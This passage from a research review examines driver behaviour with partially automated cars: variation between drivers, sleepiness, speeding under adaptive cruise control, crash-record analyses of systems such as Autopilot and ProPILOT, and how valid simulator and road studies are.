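The result also seems to conflict with the Gothenburg test-track study, in which every driver who crashed reported high trust, but those drivers gave their ratings after the crash. Someone who has never used the system can only guess at how well it works, and may change their mind within the first week of using it.

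Participants' overall opinion of automation before they drove predicted their later responses better than trust did. Those with a favorable opinion later reported less stress (a correlation of 0.47) and were much more likely to say they would rely heavily on automation when tired or distracted (0.67). The second finding is worrying, although it reflects only what participants said they would do.

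Participants' general tendency to trust technology was not significantly related to any of the 11 ratings of how they experienced automation or paid attention with it on. It was related to one of their five stated intentions. Participants who trusted technology more were less concerned about monitoring the car closely (−0.40), but with so many comparisons, this result could be due to chance. Sensation seeking, the appetite for risk and novelty, may lead some drivers to test the system's limits, and Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring it in future takeover studies.

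### Sleepiness

Sleepiness changes from day to day, so it can vary as much between one person's trips as between people. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues compared, drivers whose eyes had been closed took 1.19 seconds longer to take over than alert drivers with no secondary task. This difference is several times the effect of a hands-free visual task, but it comes from five studies or fewer. It also doesn't account for drivers who don't wake up at all, which may be the worst outcome.

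The NASA simulator experiment and the Swedish motorway study both suggest that lack of sleep is a serious problem with automation. A cautious, experienced driver who has had four hours' sleep could easily be more dangerous than a careless driver who is wide awake. Yet 55% of the Utah participants said they would rely heavily on automation if they were tired or distracted.

### Two kinds of Autopilot driver

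Drivers sometimes fall into groups that researchers did not define in advance. In *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems*, Shutko, Osafo-Yeboah and colleagues (2018) filmed 16 Tesla owners, 14 of them men, for three days. With Autopilot on, some mostly kept their hands on the wheel and others mostly kept them off.

Suppose eight drivers hold the wheel 90% of the time and eight hold it 10% of the time. The average is 50%, but no driver is close to it. A carmaker that sees only the average might conclude that drivers need a gentle reminder, when half don't need one and the other half almost completely ignore the instructions.

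The hands-off group looked away from the road no more than the hands-on group. Shutko and colleagues call the hands-off drivers "supervisors," and some may have been watching carefully. A car that checks only for hands on the wheel would send most of its reminders to these drivers and could miss someone who holds the wheel while reading a message.

Lockouts in the Tesla trial were even more unevenly spread. Mueller and colleagues recorded 16 lockouts among 14 drivers, but one driver had 12 of them and ten drivers had none. Without that one driver, the average drops from 1.1 lockouts per driver to 0.3. The decline in lockouts over the month therefore probably reflects one person's learning more than a pattern among drivers in general.

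This driver's lockouts may be partly due to the monitoring and not only to recklessness. Coders could see the driver's hands at the start of nine of the 16 sequences that ended in a lockout, and in eight of those nine, a hand was already on the wheel. Autopilot detected hands by how much they turned the wheel, so someone with a light grip could get alerts while obeying the rules. A light grip doesn't explain why anyone would let the alerts escalate until the car slowed down.

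### Why 14 drivers can't settle who is at risk

Suppose that 95 of 100 drivers look away for a dangerously long time once an hour, and the other five do it 20 times an hour. The five then account for 100 of the 195 long glances each hour, just over half. Halving the long glances by the 95 drivers would prevent about 48 an hour, while cutting those by the other five by 80% would prevent 80.

Now suppose a researcher picks 14 of these drivers at random. The chance that none of the five extreme drivers is among them is

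0.95^14 ≈ 0.49

The average would therefore be one long glance an hour in about half of such studies, and 2.4 in a study that happened to include one extreme driver. Two careful teams could study the same population with the same car and get results that differ more than twofold. Even with 30 drivers, about one study in five would include no extreme driver.

We also can't tell from the Tesla trial how common drivers like its one extreme participant are. One out of 14 is 7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 34%, and that range assumes a random sample of drivers. The participants were volunteers who agreed to be filmed, and 12 of the 14 were men. To find out whether extreme drivers tend to be young, male or short of sleep, researchers would need to study dozens of them, which would probably require hundreds or thousands of participants.

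Small studies are still useful for comparing the same people under different conditions. If nearly everyone in a group of 14 takes their hands off the wheel more in week 4 than in week 1, that is good evidence of a change, though it doesn't indicate which drivers are likely to crash.

### Whom to design for

Zhang and colleagues expect crashes to come from the extremes, so averages are of little use for judging crash risk. A car designed around the average driver is still simple to specify and suits the many people who rarely need correcting. Fewer reminders also give drivers less reason to switch the system off or strap a bottle to the wheel.

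Carmakers could instead design for the slowest drivers. Zhang and colleagues argue that engineers should focus less on making drivers respond quickly and more on giving them enough time, for example with longer-range sensors. This helps older drivers without anyone having to identify them. But earlier warnings mean more false alarms, and the approach doesn't help if the driver stays asleep or the automation fails without giving a warning.

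The third option is to adapt to the individual driver. Mueller and colleagues suggest that a car could consider how often a driver has triggered reminders during a trip, how far the alerts escalated and what the driver did afterwards. It could then respond sooner and more firmly to a driver whose attention keeps lapsing, while most drivers would notice no change. They describe this as speculative, and the trial did not test it.

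A system that adapts to the driver has to measure the driver's behavior correctly. If it mistakes a light grip for no grip, it would apply its strictest rules to people who are already holding the wheel. Drivers may also learn how the adaptive rules work, as they did with the fixed ones. A good record is not a good reason to relax the monitoring, because a driver who was attentive all week may be exhausted on Friday night.

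These approaches can be combined because they deal with different problems. A car could time its warnings for drivers who react slowly and save its strictest measures for those who repeatedly ignore the warnings on the same trip. Lockouts already work roughly like this, and 10 of the 14 Tesla drivers never experienced one.

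## Speed choice, following distance and crash records

A driver can use the safety margin that a system provides to go faster, relax or look at a phone. The OECD introduced the term "behavioral adaptation" in 1990 for changes in driving that a system's designers did not intend (Varotto, Mons and colleagues, 2022, *Do adaptive cruise control and lane keeping systems make the longitudinal vehicle control safer?*). The term applies whatever the reason for the change. One disputed explanation is risk compensation, the idea that drivers take more risks because they feel safer.

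### Wilde's thermostat and Fuller's difficulty

The Canadian psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed the strongest version of risk compensation, called risk homeostasis, in 1982. He compared drivers to thermostats. Each driver has a target level of risk, which depends on what they expect to gain and lose by taking chances. They take more risk when driving feels safer than the target and less when it feels more dangerous. In the long run, a safety device would leave crash losses per hour of driving about the same, unless it also changed how much risk people want. Under this theory, drivers who think partial automation protects them would speed up, follow more closely or look away more until the safety benefit was gone.

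Ray Fuller, an Irish psychologist, argued that drivers regulate difficulty rather than crash risk. Driving gets difficult when its demands approach what the driver can handle, and drivers keep the difficulty within a range they like, mainly by changing speed. If this is right, drivers whose car steers itself would go faster or take on another task, and would stop doing so when traffic gets heavy. The crash rate would not have to return to its old level.

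Wilde's and Fuller's theories make different predictions about airbags, which make crashes less harmful without making driving easier. Wilde would expect drivers who know they have an airbag to take more risk, while Fuller would not. Lane centering does make driving easier, so Fuller would expect some adaptation even among drivers who don't think it makes them safer. In practice, ease and safety are hard to separate. When Fuller showed people videos of roads driven at different speeds, their ratings of how difficult the driving was and how risky it felt rose almost in step.

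The main objection to risk homeostasis is that nobody can measure drivers' target level of risk in advance, so supporters can explain any result by saying that the target changed. Crashes are also too rare for drivers to notice a moderate change in their own risk. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when a collision is imminent, is a good counterexample. It prevents about half of rear-end crashes, and drivers have not canceled out this benefit. But drivers rarely notice AEB, so they may compensate more for a system they can feel working all the time. Fuller's theory has a similar measurement problem, and supervising a car for a long time may reduce both what the driver can handle and what the road demands.

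### More speeding with a set speed

Sam Monfort of IIHS led a study of speeding among 40 drivers in the four-week trials with the Volvo S90 and Range Rover Evoque. *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering* (Monfort, Reagan and colleagues, 2022) compared their speeds in free-flowing traffic with and without the systems. The table also includes the average amount over the limit, taken from a summary of the study.

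| | Manual | ACC | ACC with lane centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of speeding | 77% | 95% | 96% |
| Average excess when speeding | 6.1 mph | 7.0 mph | 7.1 mph |

Lane centering made almost no difference, so the cause probably lies in the speed control. If drivers sped up because the car was easier to drive, we might expect automatic steering to add to the effect.

According to IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021), the increase was largest where the limit was 55 mph (89 km/h). Drivers who were speeding there went a little over 1 mph faster with the systems on, which IIHS estimates would raise the risk of a fatal crash by about 10%. The estimate is based only on speed and leaves out any benefit from longer following distances or gentler braking, and the study did not examine crashes.

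Driving at a set speed could increase the time drivers spend speeding, even if they accept no more risk than before. Suppose a driver aims for 67 mph where the limit is 65. When the driver controls the speed manually, it varies around 67 mph with a standard deviation of 3 mph, so the car is over the limit about 75% of the time. If ACC holds the speed at exactly 67 mph, the car is over the limit all the time, although its average speed is the same.

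Steadier speed can't fully explain the results, because in this example it lowers the average excess when speeding from 3.3 to 2 mph, whereas Monfort's team found an increase. The ACC controls may explain the rest. Both cars let drivers change the set speed in steps of 5 mph, so someone who would drive at 62 mph by hand might settle for 65. Drivers might also not lower the set speed when the limit drops from 65 to 55, which would fit the larger effect in 55 mph zones. They also chose when to use ACC, and may have used it on stretches where they would have driven fast anyway.

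Speeding leaves the car or driver less room to recover from a mistake. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board calculates that if emergency braking could only just stop a car going 62 mph before it reached a stationary vehicle, a car going 74 mph would hit that vehicle at about 39 mph.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, made this calculation after two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. In one, in Philadelphia in 2024, a car going about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone hit stopped traffic, killing two people. Ford offered a version of ACC that followed the speed limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it or set it to go up to 20 mph over the limit. The driver was also impaired and probably using a phone,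 so speed was not the only cause.

### Less speeding in the Netherlands

Varotto and colleagues found the opposite effect on Dutch motorways. Ten people drove a BMW 5 Series or Tesla Model S for a month without ACC or lane centering, then for about two months with both available, averaging more than 12,000 km each. With ACC on, the odds that a driver would start speeding in the next ten seconds were less than half as high as in manual driving, after adjusting for factors such as current speed and acceleration. The odds were about 13 times as high when the driver pressed the accelerator to override ACC.

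The Dutch team looked for moments when drivers began speeding while following another vehicle, while Monfort's team studied free-flowing traffic, where the set speed matters most. The Dutch analysis also left out drivers who were already speeding and periods in which drivers changed their set speed, so it missed much of the speeding that drivers choose when they set ACC above the limit. It also counted only speeds high enough for a fine.

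Even so, at least one other study found an effect in the same direction as the Dutch result. In *Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology* (2024), Lennox, Scully and colleagues report that Dunn's team at Virginia Tech found that experienced drivers sped less with Level 2 automation on.

### Longer gaps behind other cars

The time gap is how long a car takes to cover the distance to the vehicle ahead. At 30 meters per second, a one-second gap is 30 meters. In the Dutch study, ACC reduced the odds that a driver would drop below a one-second gap by 93% in one make of car and 57% in the other.

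Varotto and colleagues also review earlier field tests. Several found that ACC increased the average gap and made very short gaps rarer, and one also found less harsh braking. But Morando and colleagues found that the median gap was shorter with ACC in ordinary driving on motorways and rural roads.

Longer gaps are mostly an intended effect of ACC, because the driver picks from a few settings and the car keeps the chosen gap, so they don't show that the driver has become more cautious. The benefit can disappear when ACC is switched off. In one study, gaps fell below one second in 32% of cases shortly before the driver switched ACC off and in 65% shortly after, perhaps because drivers often take over when they are about to change lanes or are already catching up with the vehicle ahead.

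A longer following gap gives an inattentive driver more time to react. Increasing the gap from 1.2 to 1.8 seconds would make up for the 0.6 seconds that Super Cruise drivers lost by having both hands off the wheel, but not for a five-second glance at a phone. Since several naturalistic studies found that drivers did more secondary tasks or looked away for longer with automation on, researchers can't work out the net effect on safety from following gaps alone.

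### Insurance claims

Crash records reflect all these effects together. The Highway Loss Data Institute compared insurance claims for 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues with different equipment. Cars with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, according to IIHS. Neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT Assist, which adds lane centering, brought any further reduction.

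For 2013–2017 BMWs and Minis, the reduction was 13% with collision warning and AEB, and 25% when the cars also had ACC. As before, adding lane centering made no significant difference. The larger reduction isn't clear evidence for ACC, because cars with ACC also had better emergency braking. It used a camera as well as radar, and on some models it worked at all speeds instead of only up to 35 mph (56 km/h).

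The claims did not record the type of road or whether the automation was on, so even a useful system might have had no visible effect. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system*, reports that only 6% of American police-reported crashes in 2021 were rear-end crashes or unintentional lane departures on interstates, the kinds that partial automation could most plausibly prevent. Reagan and colleagues found that drivers in the four-week trials had ACC or Pilot Assist on for about 40% of their miles on interstates and similar roads. If automation prevented a fifth of these crashes when it was on, the total would fall by

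6% × 40% × 20% ≈ 0.5%

Insurance claims include even more minor collisions, such as those in parking lots, so the effect there would be smaller still.

### Police reports from 17 states

Cicchino, a researcher at IIHS, tried to avoid this dilution using police reports from 2013 to 2022. She counted only crashes in which the study car hit another from behind or left its lane unintentionally, and analyzed highways and slow roads separately. She took the total distance driven from odometer readings. She compared Rogues that had ProPILOT Assist with Rogues that had only the relevant crash avoidance system, either AEB or lane departure prevention, which steers a drifting car back into its lane.

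| Crashes compared | Difference with ProPILOT Assist | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end, highways | 26% lower | 45% lower to no difference |
| Rear-end, roads up to 35 mph | 43% lower | 59% to 20% lower |
| Lane departure, highways | 25% lower | 44% lower to no difference |
| Lane departure, roads up to 35 mph | 31% lower | 49% to 7% lower |
| Lane departure, highways in the dark | 43% lower | 65% to 6% lower |

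Rogues with ProPILOT had lower crash rates on highways, but the differences were at least as large on slow roads, where drivers seldom use the system and its lane centering works only behind another vehicle. Something else about these cars or their owners probably explains much of the difference. Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have good headlights, which fits the larger difference after dark. But IIHS says better headlights reduce nighttime single-vehicle crashes by only about 15%, so they can't account for all of it. People who paid for an optional system may also drive differently.

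The comparison with slow roads also has a weakness, because Cicchino knew how far the cars had traveled in total but not how far on each type of road. Suppose owners with ProPILOT did 36% of their driving on highways, and other owners 30%. Even if the system had no effect, the first group would have 20% more highway crashes per mile of total driving and 9% fewer crashes on other roads. This would hide part of any real benefit on highways and make the system appear to help on slow roads. The study therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from ProPILOT, although it gives little evidence of one.

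BMWs with partial automation had 11% fewer lane departure crashes on highways than BMWs with lane departure prevention alone. The confidence interval runs from 32% fewer to 17% more, so partial automation could have been quite helpful or somewhat harmful.

Cicchino could tell from each car's identification number what equipment it had, but not whether the driver was using it. In the Volvo trials, individual drivers had Pilot Assist on for between 0.2% and 65% of their highway miles, so a study that treats all such drivers as users will underestimate both benefits and harms. Benefits and harms may also cancel out, for example if automation prevents some crashes by keeping a longer gap and causes others by encouraging long glances away. Finding no overall benefit therefore doesn't show that automation is harmful.

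### Comparing Autopilot with manual driving

Tesla can tell when Autopilot is on, and from 2018 it published the average distance between crashes with and without it. It counted crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or other active restraint. On average, the crash rate was 43% lower with Autopilot on than with only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, corrected this for road type. In the MIT recordings of Tesla drivers, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with limits of at least 55 mph, which he treated as freeways, compared with about 30% of manual miles. A separate American study found about twice as many crashes per mile (2.01 times) off freeways as on them. If the freeway crash rate is 1 and Autopilot has no effect at all, the expected rates are

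with Autopilot: 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 ≈ 1.07

without Autopilot: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 ≈ 1.71

The first is 37% lower than the second simply because of where people drive. After Goodall's correction, Autopilot's advantage shrank from 43% to 10%.

He also found that adjusting for the age of Tesla owners would raise the company's crash rates by 11%. This matters when comparing Tesla drivers with the general public, whose ages differ, but it should matter less when comparing Tesla driving with and without Autopilot, since many of the same people drive both ways.

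Lennox and colleagues, who work for the consulting firm Exponent, applied Goodall's method to later Tesla data and found a statistically significant advantage for Autopilot. They also point out that every statistically significant result in the crash studies they reviewed favored Level 2. This is the best case for a benefit, but it has two weaknesses. One of those results was for BMWs, and the Highway Loss Data Institute found no significant gain from adding lane centering to the cars' other systems. The Tesla analysis corrects for road type but not for weather, traffic or roadworks, and drivers tend to use automation in easy conditions.

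In *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023), Goodall notes that Tesla also changed its categories in January 2022. It revised its past figures to compare only driving with Autopilot and driving without it, which makes its earlier and later reports harder to compare.

In 2017, NHTSA announced that crashes in which airbags deployed had fallen by almost 40% in Teslas after the company introduced Autosteer, its lane-centering function. *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim* reports that independent analysts sued for the data, repeated the calculation and concluded that the claim was not well-founded. They found problems with the mileage recorded when Autosteer was installed, which is needed to calculate crash rates before and after installation.

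### Too few crashes, or too few miles

GM can also tell when Super Cruise is on, but Lennox and colleagues report that a 2022 study of the system had only eight relevant crashes. Suppose drivers use Super Cruise for 40% of their miles on suitable roads. About three of the eight crashes should then happen with it on if it has no effect on risk, and about two if it halves the risk. Eight crashes are too few to distinguish reliably between these two possibilities.

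Newer systems have more crashes on record, but researchers often don't know how far the cars traveled. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026) presents descriptive statistics from the agency's crash reports and explicitly makes no safety claims. *Driving with Influence* (Astle and Haus, 2026) compares the circumstances of crashes involving two kinds of automated system, but this comparison can't show how often either kind crashes per mile. GM and the University of Michigan published a study of newer cars in May 2026, but it mainly covered crash avoidance features, according to Guessing Headlights' *GM Says Its Driver-Assistance Tech Can Prevent Up To 86% Of Certain Crashes*.

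The crash counts are also probably incomplete. The NTSB found that the data Ford's cars sent to the company did not directly show events such as airbag deployment. It also found that manufacturers differed in how many crashes they reported and how they learned of them. A carmaker that detects more of its crashes could therefore look more dangerous than one that detects fewer.

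## What simulator, test-track and road studies can and cannot show

Crash records come from real driving but contain little about what drivers were doing before the crash. In a simulator, researchers can record every glance and pedal movement, but the driver isn't making a real trip. Ecological validity is the extent to which people behave in a study as they would in the everyday situation it is meant to represent.

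Eriksson (2017), in *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, distinguishes between a simulator's physical validity, which is how closely its cabin and handling match a real car's, and its behavioral validity, which is how closely people's driving in it matches their driving on the road. Behavioral validity is absolute if an effect is the same size in the simulator as on the road, and relative if the effect at least goes in the same direction. Drivers in his simulator took a median of 4.6 seconds to resume control, or 6.1 seconds if they had been reading. If drivers on the road took 3 and 4.5 seconds, the simulator would have relative validity for the effect of reading, but its takeover times would be too long.

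A carmaker choosing between two warning sounds needs only relative validity, because it only has to know which sound works better. Deciding how many seconds of warning drivers need requires absolute validity.

### Control or realism

In a simulator, researchers can put the same truck at the same distance in front of every driver and stage a crash without hurting anyone. But the driver is in no danger, and the simulated automation may behave differently from a real system, as *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* points out. On a test track, drivers feel the car brake and lean, but there is usually no other traffic, and the obstacle has to be soft.

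Researchers can't safely stage an emergency on supervised road drives because participants are in real traffic. A safety driver often rides along, which may make participants more careful, or less careful if they expect that person to catch their mistakes. Naturalistic recording removes the supervisor, but researchers must wait for events to happen, and no two drivers experience quite the same one.

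In a Wizard-of-Oz car, a hidden person drives while the car appears to drive itself. The Gothenburg experiments put this person in the back seat. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues reversed this arrangement in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* Their eight participants, all professional driving assessors, sat in the back of a Renault Espace behind tinted windows, with a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road ahead. A professional driver in front imitated a Level 3 system in Dutch traffic jams, and an experimenter issued takeover requests from a concealed keyboard.

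This method lets researchers use real traffic to study systems that don't exist yet. But a person can't repeat a maneuver exactly, and a skilled driver may be smoother than the software would be, which could make participants trust the car too much. In the Dutch study, four experimenters ran different sessions and estimated by eye when the gap ahead had grown enough to justify an urgent request. The assessors generally kept watching the road, although the system allowed them to look away. They might watch it less in a real Level 3 car, because in the study they were experts thinking aloud for a researcher and had been told beforehand that this was a Wizard-of-Oz car.

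### The same takeovers in a simulator and on the road

Eriksson, Banks and Stanton compared takeovers in a simulator with takeovers on the motorway. The simulator times came from an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which a computer voice asked 26 people to resume control or switch the automation back on, with no time pressure. Another 12 people did the same on the M40 and M42 in England, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot. The requests came every 30 to 45 seconds. The table shows the results for drivers without a secondary task.

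| | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to resume control | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Slowest takeover | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |
| Median time to switch automation on | 4.20 s | 3.18 s |

The simulator lacked absolute validity, because takeovers took about 48% longer there than on the road. Real danger may have made people faster on the road, but the takeover method and the drivers also differed. Simulator drivers had to press a button on a touch screen, while Tesla drivers could brake, steer or push a stalk. The Tesla drivers had also taken extra driver training and used driver assistance before. Eriksson thinks these differences mattered less than the setting, because earlier studies of other tasks in the car also found faster responses on the road.

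He also argues that the simulator had relative validity, mainly because takeover times in the two settings correlated at 0.97. But he sorted both sets of times from fastest to slowest before comparing them. Suppose three simulator drivers take 3, 4 and 8 seconds, and the matching road drivers take 6, 2 and 3. The correlation is −0.45, but sorting the road times into 2, 3 and 6 raises it above 0.99. The 0.97 is therefore evidence that the two distributions had a similar shape, with a few very slow drivers in each, but not that the simulator predicts which changes would make drivers slower.

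Testing relative validity requires comparing the same two conditions in both settings. The road drivers had no reading task, so the experiment can't show whether reading would delay them as it did in the simulator. The only comparison made in both settings is between resuming control and giving it up. Resuming control took longer in the simulator but a tenth of a second less on the road. Because the road difference is so small, this is only weak evidence against relative validity.

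Eriksson's other argument is that drivers' workload ratings did not differ significantly between the two settings. Himmels, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations Towards a Common Understanding of Driving Simulator Validity*, warn against this kind of reasoning. Eriksson's study had only 12 people in one group and 26 in the other, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Himmels and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how large a difference would matter, then testing whether the results rule it out.

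### Does a better simulator help?

A simulator can be valid for one purpose and not for another. Himmels and colleagues describe an experiment at the German Aerospace Center that compared three types of display. The type of display affected how people drove toward a speed limit sign but made no clear difference at a stop sign, probably because drivers didn't need to read the stop sign to know when to brake. In a BMW study of Level 2 driving on country roads, the findings seemed to depend on the quality of the simulator's motion system, so the team was unsure whether simpler simulators would produce the same results.

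*Mind the Gap* (Rebling, Alphan and Nenninger, 2026) compared driving in a simulator with drone recordings of real traffic. Simple lane changes matched real ones well. Maneuvers that needed more planning tended to start too early, and 26% never took place, largely because the simulator had a narrow field of view and no rear view. This is a serious limitation for takeover research, since drivers who can't see behind the car can't realistically decide whether to change lanes.

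Steering may also be worse in simulators. *Comparing Truck Driving Performance in a Simulator and Instrumented Vehicle* reports that truck drivers left their lane 0.48 times a minute in a simulator and 0.19 times a minute on the road, driving manually in both. A researcher who used that simulator and measured steering only after takeovers could mistake the simulator's effect for an effect of automation. Measuring manual driving in the same simulator as well would prevent this mistake.

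*Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 papers and sorted their 150 average takeover times into four groups, each with similar experimental conditions.

| Main type of simulator | Results without a secondary task | Average takeover time | Average crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low fidelity (60%) | 53% | 1.55 s | 0% |
| High fidelity (89%) | 32% | 2.64 s | 1.7% |
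| High fidelity (60%) | 6% | 2.54 s | 15.4% |
| Medium fidelity (90%) | 29% | 3.18 s | Not reported |

A low-fidelity simulator is typically a gaming wheel and pedals in front of ordinary monitors. The group of experiments that used these simulators most had the fastest takeovers and no crashes. This doesn't show that low-fidelity simulators make people respond faster, because the experiments were also simpler, often without a secondary task, and 73% of their results came from failures without a takeover request. The two groups that mainly used high-fidelity simulators had similar takeover times but very different crash rates, so the scenarios and tasks probably matter more than the equipment. Only 22 of the 150 results included a crash rate, and only four of those came from the group with no crashes.

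### Participants who expect trouble

Volunteers in a driving experiment usually suspect that something will happen, so they may watch more carefully than they would on the way to work. This makes drivers look safer than they are. Researchers try to avoid this bias by hiding the study's purpose and staging one surprise after a long, uneventful drive. That probably helps, although drivers in the Munich simulator may have guessed that their last session would be different.

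A second surprise in the same session is less useful because the first can make drivers more watchful. According to DEKRA's *Great need for research into human takeover from automated driving*, drivers in one experiment spent 35% of their time monitoring the drive at first, about 44% after a false alarm and 54% after a silent error. But with only one event per person, an experiment needs many drivers to give a precise result. The crash rate of 28% among the 76 drivers in Gothenburg has a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 39%, and halving that range would take about 300 drivers.

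Takeovers are also far more frequent in many experiments than in real driving. Eriksson's Tesla drivers resumed control about 12 times in 20 minutes, or once every 100 seconds. Gershon and colleagues found that Super Cruise started a takeover about once every 21 miles, which is every 18 minutes at 70 mph. Practice makes people faster. Researchers can vary the order of conditions so that practice doesn't favor one of them. This works well for comparing two warnings, but it doesn't make the takeover times realistic. The difference gives some support to the argument of de Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021) that most takeover experiments bear little resemblance to real automated driving.

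### Instructions and short sessions

Telling drivers to keep the automation on, as in Lee's experiment, or to wait for the takeover request, as in Kuehn's, discourages them from taking over early and can make them look less capable than they are. Researchers can let drivers take over whenever they like, but then some will avoid the staged event altogether. Those drivers should count as successes, because leaving them out would understate the group's ability.

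Secondary tasks raise a similar problem. Soares and colleagues found that most studies with a secondary task made it mandatory, and some rewarded participants for doing well. A driver who has to keep playing Tetris can't put the tablet down when the traffic gets heavy. Only five studies let drivers choose when to do the task in at least some of their experiments. This is more realistic, but drivers who choose to play may differ from those who don't, which makes it harder to measure the effect of the task itself.

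Most sessions are also too short for drivers to get tired or lose interest in the automation. We expect short sessions to underestimate fatigue and complacency, and to overestimate the confusion of new users. Bourrelly and colleagues, whose experiment Soares's team reviewed, found that drivers reacted more slowly and swerved more sharply after a longer period of automation. Longer sessions let researchers study fatigue, but not habits that take weeks to form. A long simulator drive can also exaggerate boredom, which may partly explain why EEG results from simulators and real roads disagree.

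### Ordinary driving isn't a fair test either

Naturalistic studies avoid staged events and most instructions. But drivers tend to use automation on easy roads, which can make automation look more distracting in video studies and safer in crash statistics than it is. Randomly assigning days without automation, as the Utah study did, deals with this bias better than statistical adjustment, but it is easier to do with people who borrow a car than with owners.

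Cameras probably make drivers behave better, at least for a while. To reduce this effect, researchers use small cameras and sometimes discard the first days of recording. Comparing automated with manual driving also helps, because the camera is there in both. But the comparison may not remove the whole effect, since drivers who know the study is about automation may be especially careful when the automation is on.

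Losing video to darkness can make a study underestimate drowsiness. Suppose drivers are drowsy for 2% of their daytime driving and 10% of their night driving, and a fifth of their driving is at night. They are drowsy 3.6% of the time overall, but researchers who lose all their night video will find only 2%. Infrared lighting solves much of this problem, although reflections from glasses can still hide the eyes. Researchers should report how much footage they lost with automation on and off, because unequal losses would also bias the comparison.

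### Coding errors, small samples and software updates

Coding mistakes affected the Volvo trial enough that the team recoded all its video. Such mistakes distort results most when a behavior is rare. Suppose drivers have both hands off the wheel 0.5% of the time in the first week and 1% in the fourth. If coders also wrongly mark hands as off in 1% of the remaining video, they will record about 1.5% and 2%, an increase of only a third when the real figure doubled.

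Mistakes like these hide real changes. Having two people code the same video helps, but the percentage of clips they agree on can be misleading. If two coders each marked 1% of clips at random, they would still agree on 98% of them, so researchers need a measure that corrects for chance. Coders who know that the automation is on may also see the distraction they expect. Covering the automation icons, as Cooper and colleagues did, largely prevents this.

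A small sample can produce an error in either direction, but the results that attract attention tend to be exaggerated. Suppose automation increases the time drivers spend looking away by 5 percentage points, and the standard error of a small study's estimate is 4 points. The estimate has to reach about 8 points to be statistically significant, so any significant increase will be more than 1.5 times the true one. Combining studies helps if researchers also publish the unremarkable results. Zhang and colleagues argue that long and short takeover times are equally interesting to publish. This is plausible for averages but less so for differences between conditions.

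If a software update improves the steering halfway through a trial, drivers may look away more in response, and researchers could mistake this for growing complacency. An update that strengthens attention reminders could instead hide real complacency. Researchers can prevent updates in cars they lend out, but usually not in cars that people own. Recording the software version helps, but it wasn't enough in the Volvo trials, where the second update coincided with changes in training and recruitment. Having drivers start at different times would also help, because an update would then reach some of them in their first week and others in their fourth.

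### Matching the design to the question

Even a perfect experiment on emergencies can't measure crash risk by itself, because the risk also depends on how often emergencies happen:

crashes per mile = emergencies per mile × share of emergencies that end in a crash

The experiment estimates what share of drivers crash in an emergency, but not how often that emergency happens. If 28% of drivers crash, an emergency that happens once every 100,000 miles leads to about one crash every 360,000 miles, while one that happens once every 10 million miles leads to about one every 36 million. The 28% may also be wrong for real roads.

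The table shows which design suits each question best and which is most likely to mislead.

| Question | Best design | Most misleading design |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Long drives on real roads, with and without automation, by rested and sleepy people | Short drives with a task every few seconds |
| Takeover time | One surprise per driver in a real car on a test track | Many expected takeovers in one session |
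| Learning the system's limits | Repeated drives over several weeks, ending in a silent failure | A questionnaire straight after training |
| Long-term change | Recordings of the same drivers for a year or more, with random days without automation | A comparison of new users with long-time owners |
| Crash risk | Crash records that include distance by road type and whether automation was on | Crash rates in staged emergencies |
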